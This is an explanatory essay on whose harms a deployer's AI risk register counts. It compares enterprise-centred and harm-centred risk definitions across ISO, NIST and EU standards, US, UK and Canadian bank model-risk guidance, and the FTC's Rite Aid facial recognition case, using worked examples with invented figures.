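# Whose harms a deployer's AI risk register counts

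## What a risk register records, and two ways of defining risk

A deployer is an organisation that uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system in its own work or in a service to others. Examples are a bank that screens payments with a machine-learning filter and a shop that answers customers through a chatbot. Deployers may build their systems or buy them. Many keep a risk register, which lists possible failures and gives the likelihood, severity, response and responsible person for each.

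Organisations use the list mainly to rank possible failures. They can't work on every failure at once, so managers give money and attention to the entries near the top. An entry's rank depends heavily on whose loss the severity score measures. An enterprise-centred assessment scores a failure by its effect on the organisation, such as losses, fines, lawsuits or a damaged reputation. A consumer-centred assessment scores the same failure by its effect on the people the organisation serves or deals with, whether or not the organisation is harmed too. The same failure can rank near the top under one method and near the bottom under the other. This difference comes from two definitions of risk, which belong to separate families of international standards.

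### The fields of one entry

*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contains a template for a risk register with twelve fields. NIST wrote it for cybersecurity, but little in the fields is specific to that subject. The table shows them filled in for an invented case, in which a bank's AI filter checks customers' payments for fraud and every year freezes some accounts whose owners have done nothing wrong. These mistaken flags are called false positives.

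| Field | What it holds | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A number for referring to the risk | 17 |
| Priority | Rank against the other entries | Low |
| Description | The scenario and its result | Fraud filter freezes the accounts of honest customers |
| Category | A heading that groups similar risks | Operations |
| Likelihood | Estimated probability before any further response | Near certain every year |
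| Impact | Consequences without any further response | $48,000 a year, "minor" |
| Exposure | Likelihood and impact combined | $48,000 a year |
| Response type | The kind of action chosen | Accept the risk |
| Response cost | Estimated cost of that action | None |
| Response description | What staff will do | Settle complaints as they come in |
| Owner | The person accountable for the risk | Head of fraud operations |
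| Status | Where the matter stands | Open, next review in a year |

A risk's ranking depends largely on its exposure figure, which is likelihood multiplied by impact, so a one-in-ten chance of losing $500,000 ranks the same as a certain loss of $50,000. In the bank's entry, the $48,000 is what the bank expects to spend on customers who complain and win. The money customers lose because of a freeze has no field of its own. The template's impact field could include it, because that field covers a scenario's consequences without specifying for whom. NIST's accompanying instructions are narrower, basing every stage of the work on the scenario's potential impact on the enterprise and its mission and business objectives.

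A low rank also limits how far up the organisation an entry goes. The staff who look after a system keep a register for it. Managers above them merge these registers and put them on a common scale, and senior executives work from a risk profile, a prioritised list of only the most significant risks. An entry that a fraud team has marked "minor" is therefore unlikely to reach the people who set the budget. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft revision of a related NIST guide, keeps this layered arrangement for information technology as a whole.

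### Who can bear the harm

Harm from a deployed AI system can fall on the firm, users, third parties or society. The firm can lose money, business or reputation. Users are the people who operate the system or talk to it, such as a patient who asks a chatbot about a dose. Third parties are people the system affects even though they don't deploy or use it, such as a pedestrian in front of a driverless car or a job applicant rejected by a screening tool. (In banking documents, "third party" means an outside supplier.) Society bears the harms that are hard to assign to particular victims, such as damage to elections.

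Customers can belong to either of the middle groups. A customer who asks the bank's chatbot about a loan is a user of the chatbot but a third party to the fraud filter, which runs in the background, perhaps without the customer's knowledge.

Australian guidance makes similar distinctions. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and harms*, part of a voluntary AI safety standard that the government updated in October 2025, lists harm to people, to groups and communities, and to societal structures such as democratic participation. It lists the organisation's own commercial, reputational and regulatory risks separately. The Australian Government's *Understand your impact*, a checklist for organisations that use AI, puts the question of who may be harmed before the questions of how severe and how likely the harm is. That order makes sense because the severity of an error depends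 on the person it affects. A chatbot's wrong answer about stock inconveniences someone buying clothes but can injure someone seeking prescription medicine.

### Risk to objectives and risk of harm

The 2018 edition of ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard for risk management, is the current one and defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The EU Agency for Railways (ERA) reproduces the definition and its notes in its glossary entry *Risk*. An effect is any deviation from what the organisation expected, good or bad, so the definition covers unexpected gains as well as losses.

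These objectives are the organisation's. ISO (2018) gives the standard's scope as "managing risk faced by organizations", and the introduction to the 2009 edition was more explicit, describing the effect of uncertainty on "an organization's objectives". A third edition has reached the committee stage, and the summary in ISO's *Risk management* keeps the same scope.

Two later standards, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems and ISO/IEC 23894 on managing AI risk, apply this definition to AI. Leone de Castris's blog post for the Alan Turing Institute, *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, puts both in an "organisational" group that follows ISO 31000. European standards bodies have since adopted ISO/IEC 23894 (iTeh Standards, *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024*, 2024).

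The other definition comes from safety engineering. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish Guide 51, which advises the writers of standards on how to treat safety. It defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. IADC's *Harm*, an entry in the drilling contractors' online lexicon, shows that the 1999 edition had "physical injury" where the 2014 edition has only "injury". Neither version depends on the organisation's objectives, so an injury counts in full even if the company responsible never pays for it.

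The standards bodies knew they had two vocabularies. *Risk management vocabulary guidelines for use in standards* (2002), the British Standards Institution's description of an earlier general glossary, refers readers to Guide 51 for safety matters.

The European Union's AI Act, which has been taking effect in stages since 2024, defines risk in the same way as Guide 51. Leone de Castris quotes the same formula for both, with harm extended to cover interference with a person's fundamental rights. *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (Evas, 2024), a set of European Commission slides, presents the Act as product regulation for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

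That choice created a practical problem, because the Commission wanted technical standards that companies could follow to comply with the Act, and the existing international ones had a different purpose. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, finds that they tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, and that there are "fundamental differences" between this and dealing with risks to individuals.

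European standards bodies have been drafting their own text, prEN 18228, which went out for comment in May 2026. Under its scope clause, in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, the document is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", which is nearly the opposite of ISO's scope. It covers damage to property or the environment only where that damage can affect people's health, safety or rights. The draft requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't set an acceptable level itself.

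The draft is mainly for providers, the organisations that develop an AI system or sell it under their own name. A bank that buys its fraud filter is a deployer and would not normally count as a provider. The Act separately requires some deployers to write an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights. A deployer still has to choose a definition of risk for its everyday register.

### The NIST framework between the two

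Many organisations consult the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that draws on both ways of defining risk. Its chapter *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a measure of an event's probability together with the size of its consequences, which resembles the definition in Guide 51. The chapter takes from ISO 31000 the idea that consequences may be positive as well as negative.

On the question of who can suffer harm, the framework is as broad as any of these documents. The chapter names individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet. A diagram sorts examples into three classes, which the web page *Framing AI risks* transcribes:

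- harm to people, which takes in a person's liberties, rights or safety, discrimination against a group, and harm to society
- harm to an organisation, meaning its operations, its reputation, security breaches or monetary loss
- harm to an ecosystem, such as the global financial system, a supply chain or the natural environment

The first class merges users, third parties and much of society. But NIST warns that an AI system can harm communities that do not use it directly.

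The framework leaves decisions about risk largely to the organisation. It sets no level of risk tolerance, which it defines as the readiness of an organisation, or of anyone else with a role in the system's life, to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. Where no outside rule exists, the organisation defines a reasonable tolerance for itself. It also decides which risks rank highest, and it should include AI risk in its wider enterprise risk management. Yet the same chapter describes residual risk, the risk left after treatment, as falling directly on end users and affected communities, so the organisation sets the tolerance for risk that other people bear. The main check on this is an instruction to stop development and deployment safely when the risk becomes unacceptable, for instance when severe harm is already occurring.

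Leone de Castris classes the NIST framework as organisational. That fits how the framework treats risk tolerance, but it understates how widely the framework defines who can be harmed. A deployer could follow the framework conscientiously and produce either kind of register.

NIST has not yet replaced the 2023 text. The project's main page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, gives the release date as January 26, 2023, and in June 2026 it carried a notice that version 1.0 "is being revised". In August 2026, the notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) still described the revision as in progress. Since the 2023 release, NIST has added supporting documents, including a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note on critical infrastructure in April 2026.

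According to the same notice, the White House told NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the new version. The harm from misinformation and climate change falls largely on society and the environment, and a single firm seldom bears much of it. Cutting those references would shorten the list of harms in the area where enterprise-centred registers are already weakest.

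### The frozen accounts, worked through

Invented figures for the bank's entry show how large the gap between the two assessments can be. The filter wrongly freezes 4,000 accounts a year, and each freeze costs the account holder $250 in late fees, missed payments and lost time. Account holders therefore lose 4,000 × $250 = $1,000,000 a year before any compensation. Two per cent, or 80 people, complain and win redress. Each successful complaint costs the bank $600, so the bank loses 80 × $600 = $48,000.

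The internalised share is the cost that a harm brings back to the organisation, divided by the whole harm to others. For the bank it is:

internalised share = (fraction who win redress × cost to the bank per case) ÷ harm per person = 0.02 × 600 ÷ 250 = 4.8%

The number of frozen accounts cancels out, so a bank ten times the size, with the same filter and the same pattern of complaints, would also bear 4.8 per cent.

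Suppose the bank's severity scale rates any loss under $100,000 a year as "minor". At $48,000, the entry is rated minor and overlooked. If the scale measured customers' losses instead, the entry would be at ten times the threshold. Each wrongful freeze costs the bank only $12 on average, so the filter would have to catch more than 8,300 honest customers a year, at a cost to them of about $2.1 million, before the bank no longer rated the entry as minor.

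The complaints process also affects the score. If a longer form halved the number of successful claims, the bank's loss would fall to $24,000 and the entry would look better. The filter would still freeze as many accounts as before, but fewer people would get anything back.

The low score then affects how the bank responds to the risk. If a member of staff checked each case before a freeze, at a cost of $150,000 a year, the number of mistakes might halve. On the bank's own figures, this would save it only $24,000, so a manager who reads only the enterprise-centred entry has good reason to reject the proposal, even though customers would be $500,000 better off before compensation.

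### The case for counting the firm's loss

There are still serious reasons to centre a risk register on the enterprise. Directors have duties that nobody else in the organisation performs. NIST assigns the tracking of key enterprise risks to top-level officers and board members because they have reporting duties and fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act in the interest of the body they serve. It describes the common purpose of enterprise risk management as safeguarding the mission, finances and reputation. A bank's board neglects its job if it cannot tell which failures might exhaust the bank's capital, and a bank that collapses harms its customers too. The 2026 US guidance on model risk at banks also centres on loss to the bank.

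A register also needs a common unit so that executives can compare a software fault with a lawsuit or a lost supplier. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the bulletin that announced Witte's draft, recommends describing technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with other enterprise risks when allocating resources. Expressing risks in dollars is difficult, and NIST concedes that the methods for cybersecurity are often ad hoc.

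Scales for harm to people also have problems. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate AI risks on a five-step scale that combined deaths, financial damage and intangible harms. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. The researchers acknowledge that the thresholds at a given step may not be equivalent, and that some experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, cite evidence that curators of a public database of AI incidents often give the same incident different severity ratings. They propose ranking harms by severity without assigning each a number, which avoids some false precision but makes it hard for a finance director to weigh the harms against a budget.

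The third advantage is that every entry in the register has a named owner who must answer for it. Harm to society at large has no obvious owner, and Saeri and colleagues note that even well-understood risks can persist when responsibility is diffuse.

A defender can add that an organisation's objectives need not be selfish. The 2009 edition of ISO's risk vocabulary, quoted in InterPARES Trust's *ISO 73, 2009*, gives health and safety goals and environmental goals as examples of objectives. A hospital that makes patient safety an objective will count harm to patients under ISO's definition without changing its method.

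The law can push a selfish firm in the same direction. In the invented bank, a one per cent yearly chance of a $10 million penalty would add $100,000 to the expected loss, which would raise the entry to $148,000 and move it out of the "minor" band. But this result is sensitive to the estimated chance of a penalty. If the risk team put it at half a per cent, the total would be $98,000 and the entry would be minor again, even though nothing would change for customers.

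An enterprise-centred register, however, counts harm to other people only when it becomes a cost to the firm. Measuring risk in dollars and giving each risk an owner don't require that restriction. The customers' $1,000,000 loss is already in dollars, and the head of fraud operations could answer for it as easily as for the bank's $48,000. Directors' duties are a good reason to record harm to the firm, but a much weaker reason to leave out harm to others. A register could have two impact columns, one for the firm and one for everyone else.

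Vei and colleagues argue that AI risk frameworks have so far taken the internal view and largely overlooked the people who experience the harm. This is too sweeping a claim about all frameworks, given the NIST list and the AI Act, but it fits a register that has only the firm's column. Saeri and colleagues describe the wider pattern as a form of moral hazard, because those most exposed to AI risks are not always best placed to reduce them. Their experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as regulators.

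Leone de Castris gives the example of a technically sound and profitable system that causes psychological harm, such as addiction, to some of the people who interact with it. The firm may bear almost none of this harm, and these users' continued use may even add to its revenue.

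## Model risk at US banks: loss to the bank

In 2011, US regulators issued general guidance on controlling errors from the statistical models that banks use. Under the guidance, a model is a quantitative method that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Many machine-learning systems fit that description. A bank that follows the guidance lists its models, rates how much each one matters and checks the important ones closely. The resulting list is close to a risk register for the bank's AI, in which a model's rank depends mainly on how much its failure would harm the bank.

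Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks trusted risk and valuation models that underestimated how many investments could fail together, and too few people independently challenged the results, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion column in American Banker. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, responded with guidance that the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it with a shorter document, SR 26-2.

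### How a bank checks its models

Model risk management starts with an inventory, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes as a record of the models a bank is using or developing, with enough detail to understand each model's risks. The bank then rates each model's materiality, or how much it matters to the bank. Models with a high rating get close scrutiny at every later stage, while those with a low rating can get very little.

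Reviewers then validate the model, usually before its first use. They examine its design, assumptions and choice of data, and judge whether the method suits the job. They also carry out outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with actual results. If a model forecast that 2 per cent of loans would default and 3 per cent did, they look for the reason. In back-testing, a common form of outcomes analysis, they compare forecasts with actual results from a period that the developers did not use to build the model.

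The bank keeps monitoring a model after launch because products, customers and markets change. When results fall outside the bank's own limits, staff may adjust the model, recalibrate it or build a new one.

At every stage, the regulators want "effective challenge", which is criticism from experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have the standing to get a model changed. The 2011 guidance was stricter about how to arrange this. It called for a review of every model at least once a year, a requirement the new version omits, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Another firm's summary, Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), adds that the agencies now put less weight on separating reviewers from developers in the bank's reporting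 lines and pay.

### One added word in the definition

The 2011 letter, circulated by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco as *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management*, defined model risk as "the potential for adverse consequences" when a bank bases decisions on model results that are wrong or misapplied. The Federal Reserve's 2026 text defines it as "the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models".

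The 2011 guidance, which the FDIC reissued as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), gave three examples of what model risk can lead to, all of them harms to the bank: financial loss, poor business and strategic decisions, and damage to the bank's reputation. It also called for more rigorous controls where a model's failure would be particularly harmful to the bank's financial condition.

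But the older definition was open-ended. The regulators wrote of adverse consequences "including financial loss", so a reviewer worried about customers could argue that harm to them also counted. The 2026 wording makes that argument harder. Its examples are lost money, mistakes in the bank's accounts and reports, and bad decisions about finance or risk, "among other types of risk events". It no longer lists damage to reputation.

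The method for rating materiality strongly indicates that the new definition refers to the bank's finances. The definition itself doesn't specify whose finances count, so a literal reading would also include a borrower's late fee as an adverse financial consequence.

### Two models through the rating

Under SR 26-2, a model's materiality depends on its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is the significance of the model's output for the bank's business decisions, and a bank can measure it by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is a judgement about what the bank uses the model for. Models that help the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally rank higher. The 2011 text called materiality an important consideration but, as Sullivan & Cromwell point out, gave banks no framework for assessing it.

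The table applies the two factors to a pair of invented models at one large bank. One forecasts losses on most of the bank's lending. The other ranks requests for payment pauses on a small book of car loans by how much money each pause is likely to save the bank. Borrowers can ask for a pause when they lose a job or fall ill. Staff deal with high-ranked requests within days, and the rest wait about three months.

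| | Loss forecast | Hardship sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Loan book | $80 billion | $40 million |
| People affected | No borrower directly | 4,000 borrowers, of whom 600 a year ask for relief |
| Plausible error | Forecasts losses of 2.0% when 2.1% is right | Leaves 60 urgent requests a year in the slow queue |
| Cost to the bank | $80 million too little in reserve | $15,000 a year |
| Cost to borrowers | None directly | $165,000 a year |
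| Exposure | Very high | Very low |
| Purpose | Financial reporting and control of credit risk | Order of work in a service team |
| Likely treatment | Full validation | Listing and monitoring |

For the second model, suppose 45 of the 60 people keep up their payments by borrowing elsewhere or skipping other bills, at a cost of $1,000 each. The other 15 fall behind and lose the car, which costs each of them $8,000, including lost work. The 60 people's losses total $45,000 + $120,000 = $165,000. The bank sells the 15 cars and recovers most of what it lent, so it loses $1,000 a car, or $15,000 in total. Its internalised share is $15,000 / $165,000, or about 9 per cent.

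The loss forecast gets a high rating on both factors. The bank can defensibly give the hardship model the lowest rating. If a bank deems a model immaterial, the Federal Reserve text allows it to limit risk management to identifying the model, monitoring its performance, and watching for conditions that would make it material later. The stated measures don't include the number of people affected or how seriously an error affects them.

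SR 26-2 still does not forbid a bank from rating the model higher. Purpose is a qualitative test, so managers could raise the rating because they see fair treatment of struggling borrowers as a legal duty, or simply as important.

Even if the bank counted the harm to borrowers in full, the hardship model would still rank below the loss forecast, because $165,000 is far less than $80 million. A bank that ranks models only by dollars would be right to validate the forecast first. But a low rank also means the hardship model doesn't get the kind of check that would reveal its errors. Independent staff would probably find the pattern if they reread 100 slow-queue requests, but that would cost $20,000, which is more than the bank loses to the errors in a year.

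### Errors that validation would count as successes

Full validation might not help much. In the 2026 text, outcomes analysis assesses performance "relative to model objectives and business use". The hardship model's objective is to give relief where it saves the bank money. Suppose an ill borrower gets no pause and keeps paying by going without medicine. The model ranked the request low because a pause would save the bank nothing. The borrower did go on to pay, so the ranking was correct by the model's objective.

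So the validation file counts 45 of the 60 misplaced requests as successes, and only the 15 repossessions look like mistakes. Reviewers would calculate an error rate of 15 in 600, or 2.5 per cent, and could reasonably report that the model works. Someone who checked the model against which borrowers urgently needed help would find an error rate of 60 in 600, or 10 per cent.

Other failures leave no outcome to analyse. For example, borrowers who withdraw their request during the wait may drop out of the data. An average also doesn't show which borrowers bear the errors. Most of the 60 could have irregular incomes, because the developers trained the model on people with monthly salaries, but the overall rate would still be 2.5 per cent and nobody would have a reason to split it by group.

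Staff who work with the model have little incentive to raise any of this. In the FDIC edition of the 2011 guidance, regulators warned that users are less likely to challenge a result that gives them an advantage, and that users may wrongly believe model risk is low because the outcomes look favourable to the institution. Late fees from the slow queue are one such outcome. The matching passages of the 2026 text still recommend listening to users but omit the warning.

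### What the guidance leaves to other law

Defenders of SR 26-2 can reply that it is guidance on one kind of risk, written to keep banks solvent. It also isn't binding. The agencies say it sets no enforceable standard and promise that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A bank can still rate its models by harm to borrowers if it wants to.

The promise also means that a bank won't face criticism under the guidance for ignoring borrowers when it rates its models. The position was less clear before 2026. SR 11-7 was also formally non-binding, but regulators attached supervisory expectations to it, and according to the American Banker column, the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, classed it as effectively a rule. The column predicts that examiners will keep asking how a bank tests its systems, regardless of the guidance's formal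 status.

A footnote to SR 26-2 preserves regulators' power to act on "violations of law or unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. Consumer-protection and fair-lending laws apply to the hardship model however the bank rates it, and large banks have compliance departments to handle those laws. One could argue, then, that the model inventory can safely concentrate on the bank's own losses because the compliance department is responsible for protecting customers.

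That division of labour is reasonable as long as the other channels work, but it has become harder to see in the written guidance. The OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models, including an appendix on both safety and compliance issues, on the day the agencies issued SR 26-2, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's legal mission is also wider than solvency, since its founding statute makes it responsible for fair access to financial services and fair treatment of customers.

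Two of those channels gave a bank a financial reason to record harm to customers, until regulators weakened both in 2026. One was the fear that a supervisor would object to the damage such harm did to the bank's reputation. The other was liability for lending practices that fall harder on some groups than on others.

### Reputation risk after June 2026

Bad publicity can turn a customer's loss into the bank's loss, and bank examiners used to be able to criticise a bank for this risk before any bad publicity appeared. A final rule from the OCC and the FDIC (2026), which took effect on June 9, 2026, bars both agencies from criticising a bank, or taking adverse action against it, on the basis of reputation risk. The notice from the FDIC (2026) defines this as the risk that an activity harms public perception of a bank for reasons "not clearly and directly related" to its finances or operations.

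The Federal Reserve also deleted reputation risk from its guidance on rating banks' risk management, in connection with a June 2025 announcement (Federal Reserve, 2026). A rule it proposed in February 2026, *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk or Other Supervisory Tools*, would make the removal permanent.

The OCC and FDIC gave evidence for the change. The OCC's reputation ratings did not help to forecast bank failures once analysts took account of the standard composite rating of a bank's condition, and formal supervisory warnings that mentioned reputation did not predict failures. The agencies added that examiners are poor at guessing public opinion, and that the concept of reputation risk had allowed them to push banks into closing the accounts of lawful but unpopular customers, a harm to customers that counts in favour of the rule.

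The statistical evidence, though, concerns only harm to the bank. It shows that reputation ratings were useless for predicting which banks would collapse, but not whether they helped examiners stop banks from mistreating people. One commenter on the proposal argued that they did, by letting examiners intervene early when discriminatory or predatory practices were developing. Others feared that the proposal would remove a deterrent against scandals such as fraudulent accounts. The FDIC and OCC replied that such practices remain illegal and that examiners will keep checking for compliance. This is a fair answer for clearly illegal conduct, but a weaker one for harmful but possibly lawful conduct, which may well include a slow queue for sick borrowers.

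The rule restricts only regulators, so a bank can still keep a reputation entry in its own register, and many have commercial reasons to. For the hardship model, the practical loss is probably small, because 60 people a year who have never met and don't know that a model ranked them rarely attract news coverage. Considering reputation was more useful for identifying scandals that were already close to becoming public.

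### Disparate impact and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act

The legal channel was stronger. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), passed in 1974 and widened in 1976, forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics in "any aspect of a credit transaction". For nearly fifty years Regulation B, which implements the act, recognised an "effects test", better known as disparate impact. A lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group and lacked a legitimate business justification, even if nobody meant to discriminate. The official commentary explicitly applied this test to credit-scoring systems.

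The effects test suits statistical models, which can produce unequal results without anyone intending them. Suppose Black borrowers made up most of the people with irregular incomes in the slow queue. The test would have given the bank's lawyers a reason to measure the difference and look for a ranking method that reduced it. A lawsuit might have failed, because Regulation B tied the test to decisions on creditworthiness and a hardship queue is arguably something else, but the possibility of one was enough to put a dollar figure in the register.

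The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has removed the effects test from Regulation B. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), provides that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) does not authorise disparate-impact liability. The Bureau argues that the Act lacks the effects-based language the Supreme Court has relied on in other statutes. The earlier regulation rested on the legislative history, including a 1976 Senate report under which courts and agencies "are free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA authorises disparate-impact liability.

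The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, but the CFPB had already told Congress in the spring that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission ended its own disparate-impact enforcement in August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

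Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, D.C., in May. Two of these plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fairness testing to lenders, a business that depends partly on lenders having a legal reason to test. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule came into force on schedule, and written arguments will run until January 12, 2027. According to the same commentary, the losing side will probably appeal, and the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced the second case, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed on October 29. Lenders work under the revised Regulation B unless a court sets the rule aside.

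Intentional discrimination is still illegal, including choosing a neutral-looking variable because it stands in for race. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so a bank still has reason to test its mortgage models. The invented hardship model deals with car loans, which the Act doesn't cover.

Suppose the bank once put the yearly chance of a $5 million ECOA judgment over the hardship model at 1 per cent. That added $50,000 to the $15,000 it loses on repossessed cars, for a register entry of $65,000. If its lawyers lower that estimate to 0.1 per cent after July 2026, the entry falls to $20,000. Borrowers still lose $165,000, and if the bank also cancels its group-by-group testing, it will no longer know which borrowers lose most.

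A cautious bank may keep testing in case a court restores the old rule, and it might also find a commercial reason to do so. Rouzer cites an estimate that financial institutions would take in another $2 billion a year if Black customers had the same access to their products as white customers. Although this argument comes from a consumer organisation, it appeals to the bank's own interests, and it works only where fairer treatment brings in money, which faster relief for borrowers who would have paid anyway does not.

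### Generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces text, images or code, or agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The agencies say they excluded both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models remain in scope. The Federal Reserve text directs banks to use their existing risk management and governance practices to determine the right controls for anything out of scope. Sullivan & Cromwell stresses that this is not an exemption, since the general expectations for banks still apply. In April the OCC announced that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

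Whether SR 26-2 covers a tool depends on the technology, even when the job is the same. Suppose the bank used a tool to sort hardship requests, and a borrower waited three months for an answer. The borrower would be in the same position whichever technology the bank used. If the tool were a fixed rule, such as putting anyone with two missed payments last, SR 26-2 would not treat it as a model. A language model that read borrowers' letters and ranked them would also be outside the guidance. A trained statistical classifier would be a model, though perhaps an immaterial one.

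Banks therefore have to write their own method for the systems that deal most directly with customers. The American Banker column supports removing a framework that did not fit these systems, but criticizes the regulators for not replacing it. It cites a 2026 Deloitte report in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, while 21 per cent had a mature way of governing them. A bank that adds agents to its model inventory will probably rate them by exposure and purpose, as it does its other models, and so overlook harm to customers.

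### The British and Canadian definitions

Regulators elsewhere define model risk more broadly. The Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, keeps the general phrase "adverse consequences" for the results of model errors or misuse of a model's output. These include a weaker financial position, a breach of law or regulation, and damage to the firm's reputation. Guideline E-23, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect in May 2027. It expressly includes AI and machine-learning models and defines model risk by adverse financial, operational or reputational consequences.

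| Document | Consequences in or alongside the definition | Breach of law |
|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (US, 2011) | Financial loss, poor decisions, damaged reputation | Outside the definition |
| SR 26-2 (US, 2026) | Financial | In a footnote on enforcement |
| SS1/23 (UK) | Financial, legal, reputational | Inside the definition |
| E-23 (Canada) | Financial, operational, reputational | Outside the definition |

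All four documents focus on the firm. The British wording is the most useful to a reviewer because it counts unlawful treatment of customers as a model risk in itself, even before any fine. It also makes model risk depend on current consumer law, including the UK's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers.

The rating rules also differ. SS1/23 allows a bank to measure a model's size by the number of customers it applies to, as well as by money. Counting customers would barely raise the hardship model's rating, because the model applies to only 4,000 borrowers. E-23 includes the impact on customers among the qualitative factors in a model's risk rating, so a Canadian bank would have a stated reason to consider how a three-month delay affects a borrower who is ill.

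## Facial recognition at Rite Aid: harm to shoppers

Under US consumer-protection law, an injury to a customer can be unlawful even if it costs the company nothing. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces much of this law, applied that law to the drugstore chain Rite Aid. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The most detailed account is the complaint the FTC (2023) filed in federal court. Rite Aid settled, so no court tested the complaint's allegations at trial.

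### From a photograph to a confrontation

Rite Aid bought the technology from two suppliers, one after the other, and used it to build a watchlist of "persons of interest", many of them people it believed had stolen or tried to steal from a store. Each entry, called an enrolment, held a photograph and, if staff knew them, a name, a year of birth and a note of the alleged conduct. Many photographs came from security cameras or employees' phones, and they were often blurry or badly lit. Rite Aid generally kept them indefinitely. It trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to at least tens of thousands of people.

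Cameras photographed shoppers as they came in, and the software compared each face with the list. It gave each likely match a confidence score, which rated how strongly the two images appeared to show the same person. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its suppliers, staff received an alert on a phone. The alert showed both photographs and an instruction but generally not the score. For most enrolments, the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

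Staff often went further than their instructions. When instructed only to observe a shopper or offer customer service, they recorded asking the shopper to leave more often than they recorded observing. Rite Aid also told staff to call out the enrolled person's name before asking anyone to leave, but by July 2020 most enrolments had no name. Staff recorded thousands of cases in which they asked people to leave because of a match to a photograph with no name.

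A longer watchlist makes false matches more likely, because the software checks each shopper against every face on it. If one comparison in 20 million produced a false match, a list of 20,000 faces would trigger a false alert for about one innocent shopper in 1,000, and a list of 40,000 for about one in 500. Each added face gives the store another chance to catch a thief, but slightly raises the risk of a false alert for every other shopper.

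### Where the false matches fell

Most of the FTC's numbers cover December 2019 to July 2020. In those months Rite Aid staff recorded thousands of false positives, although they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts. More than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the store that had enrolled the person. More than 2,000 came so soon after an alert for the same person in a distant city that one person could not plausibly have triggered both.

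A few bad photographs caused much of the harm. One set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores. Another, which a Bronx store uploaded in May 2020, produced over 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5 per cent of all alerts in that period. More than 99 per cent of that photograph's alerts were in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3 per cent of them, in every case "Bad Match", but Rite Aid left the photograph on the list.

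The system was also more common in areas where white people were not the largest group. These areas had about 20 per cent of Rite Aid's stores but about 60 per cent of the stores with facial recognition. On those figures, a store in these areas was about six times as likely to have the system as a store elsewhere. Rite Aid had prioritised "urban" areas and stores along public transport routes, and according to the FTC it never considered how that choice would affect minority groups.

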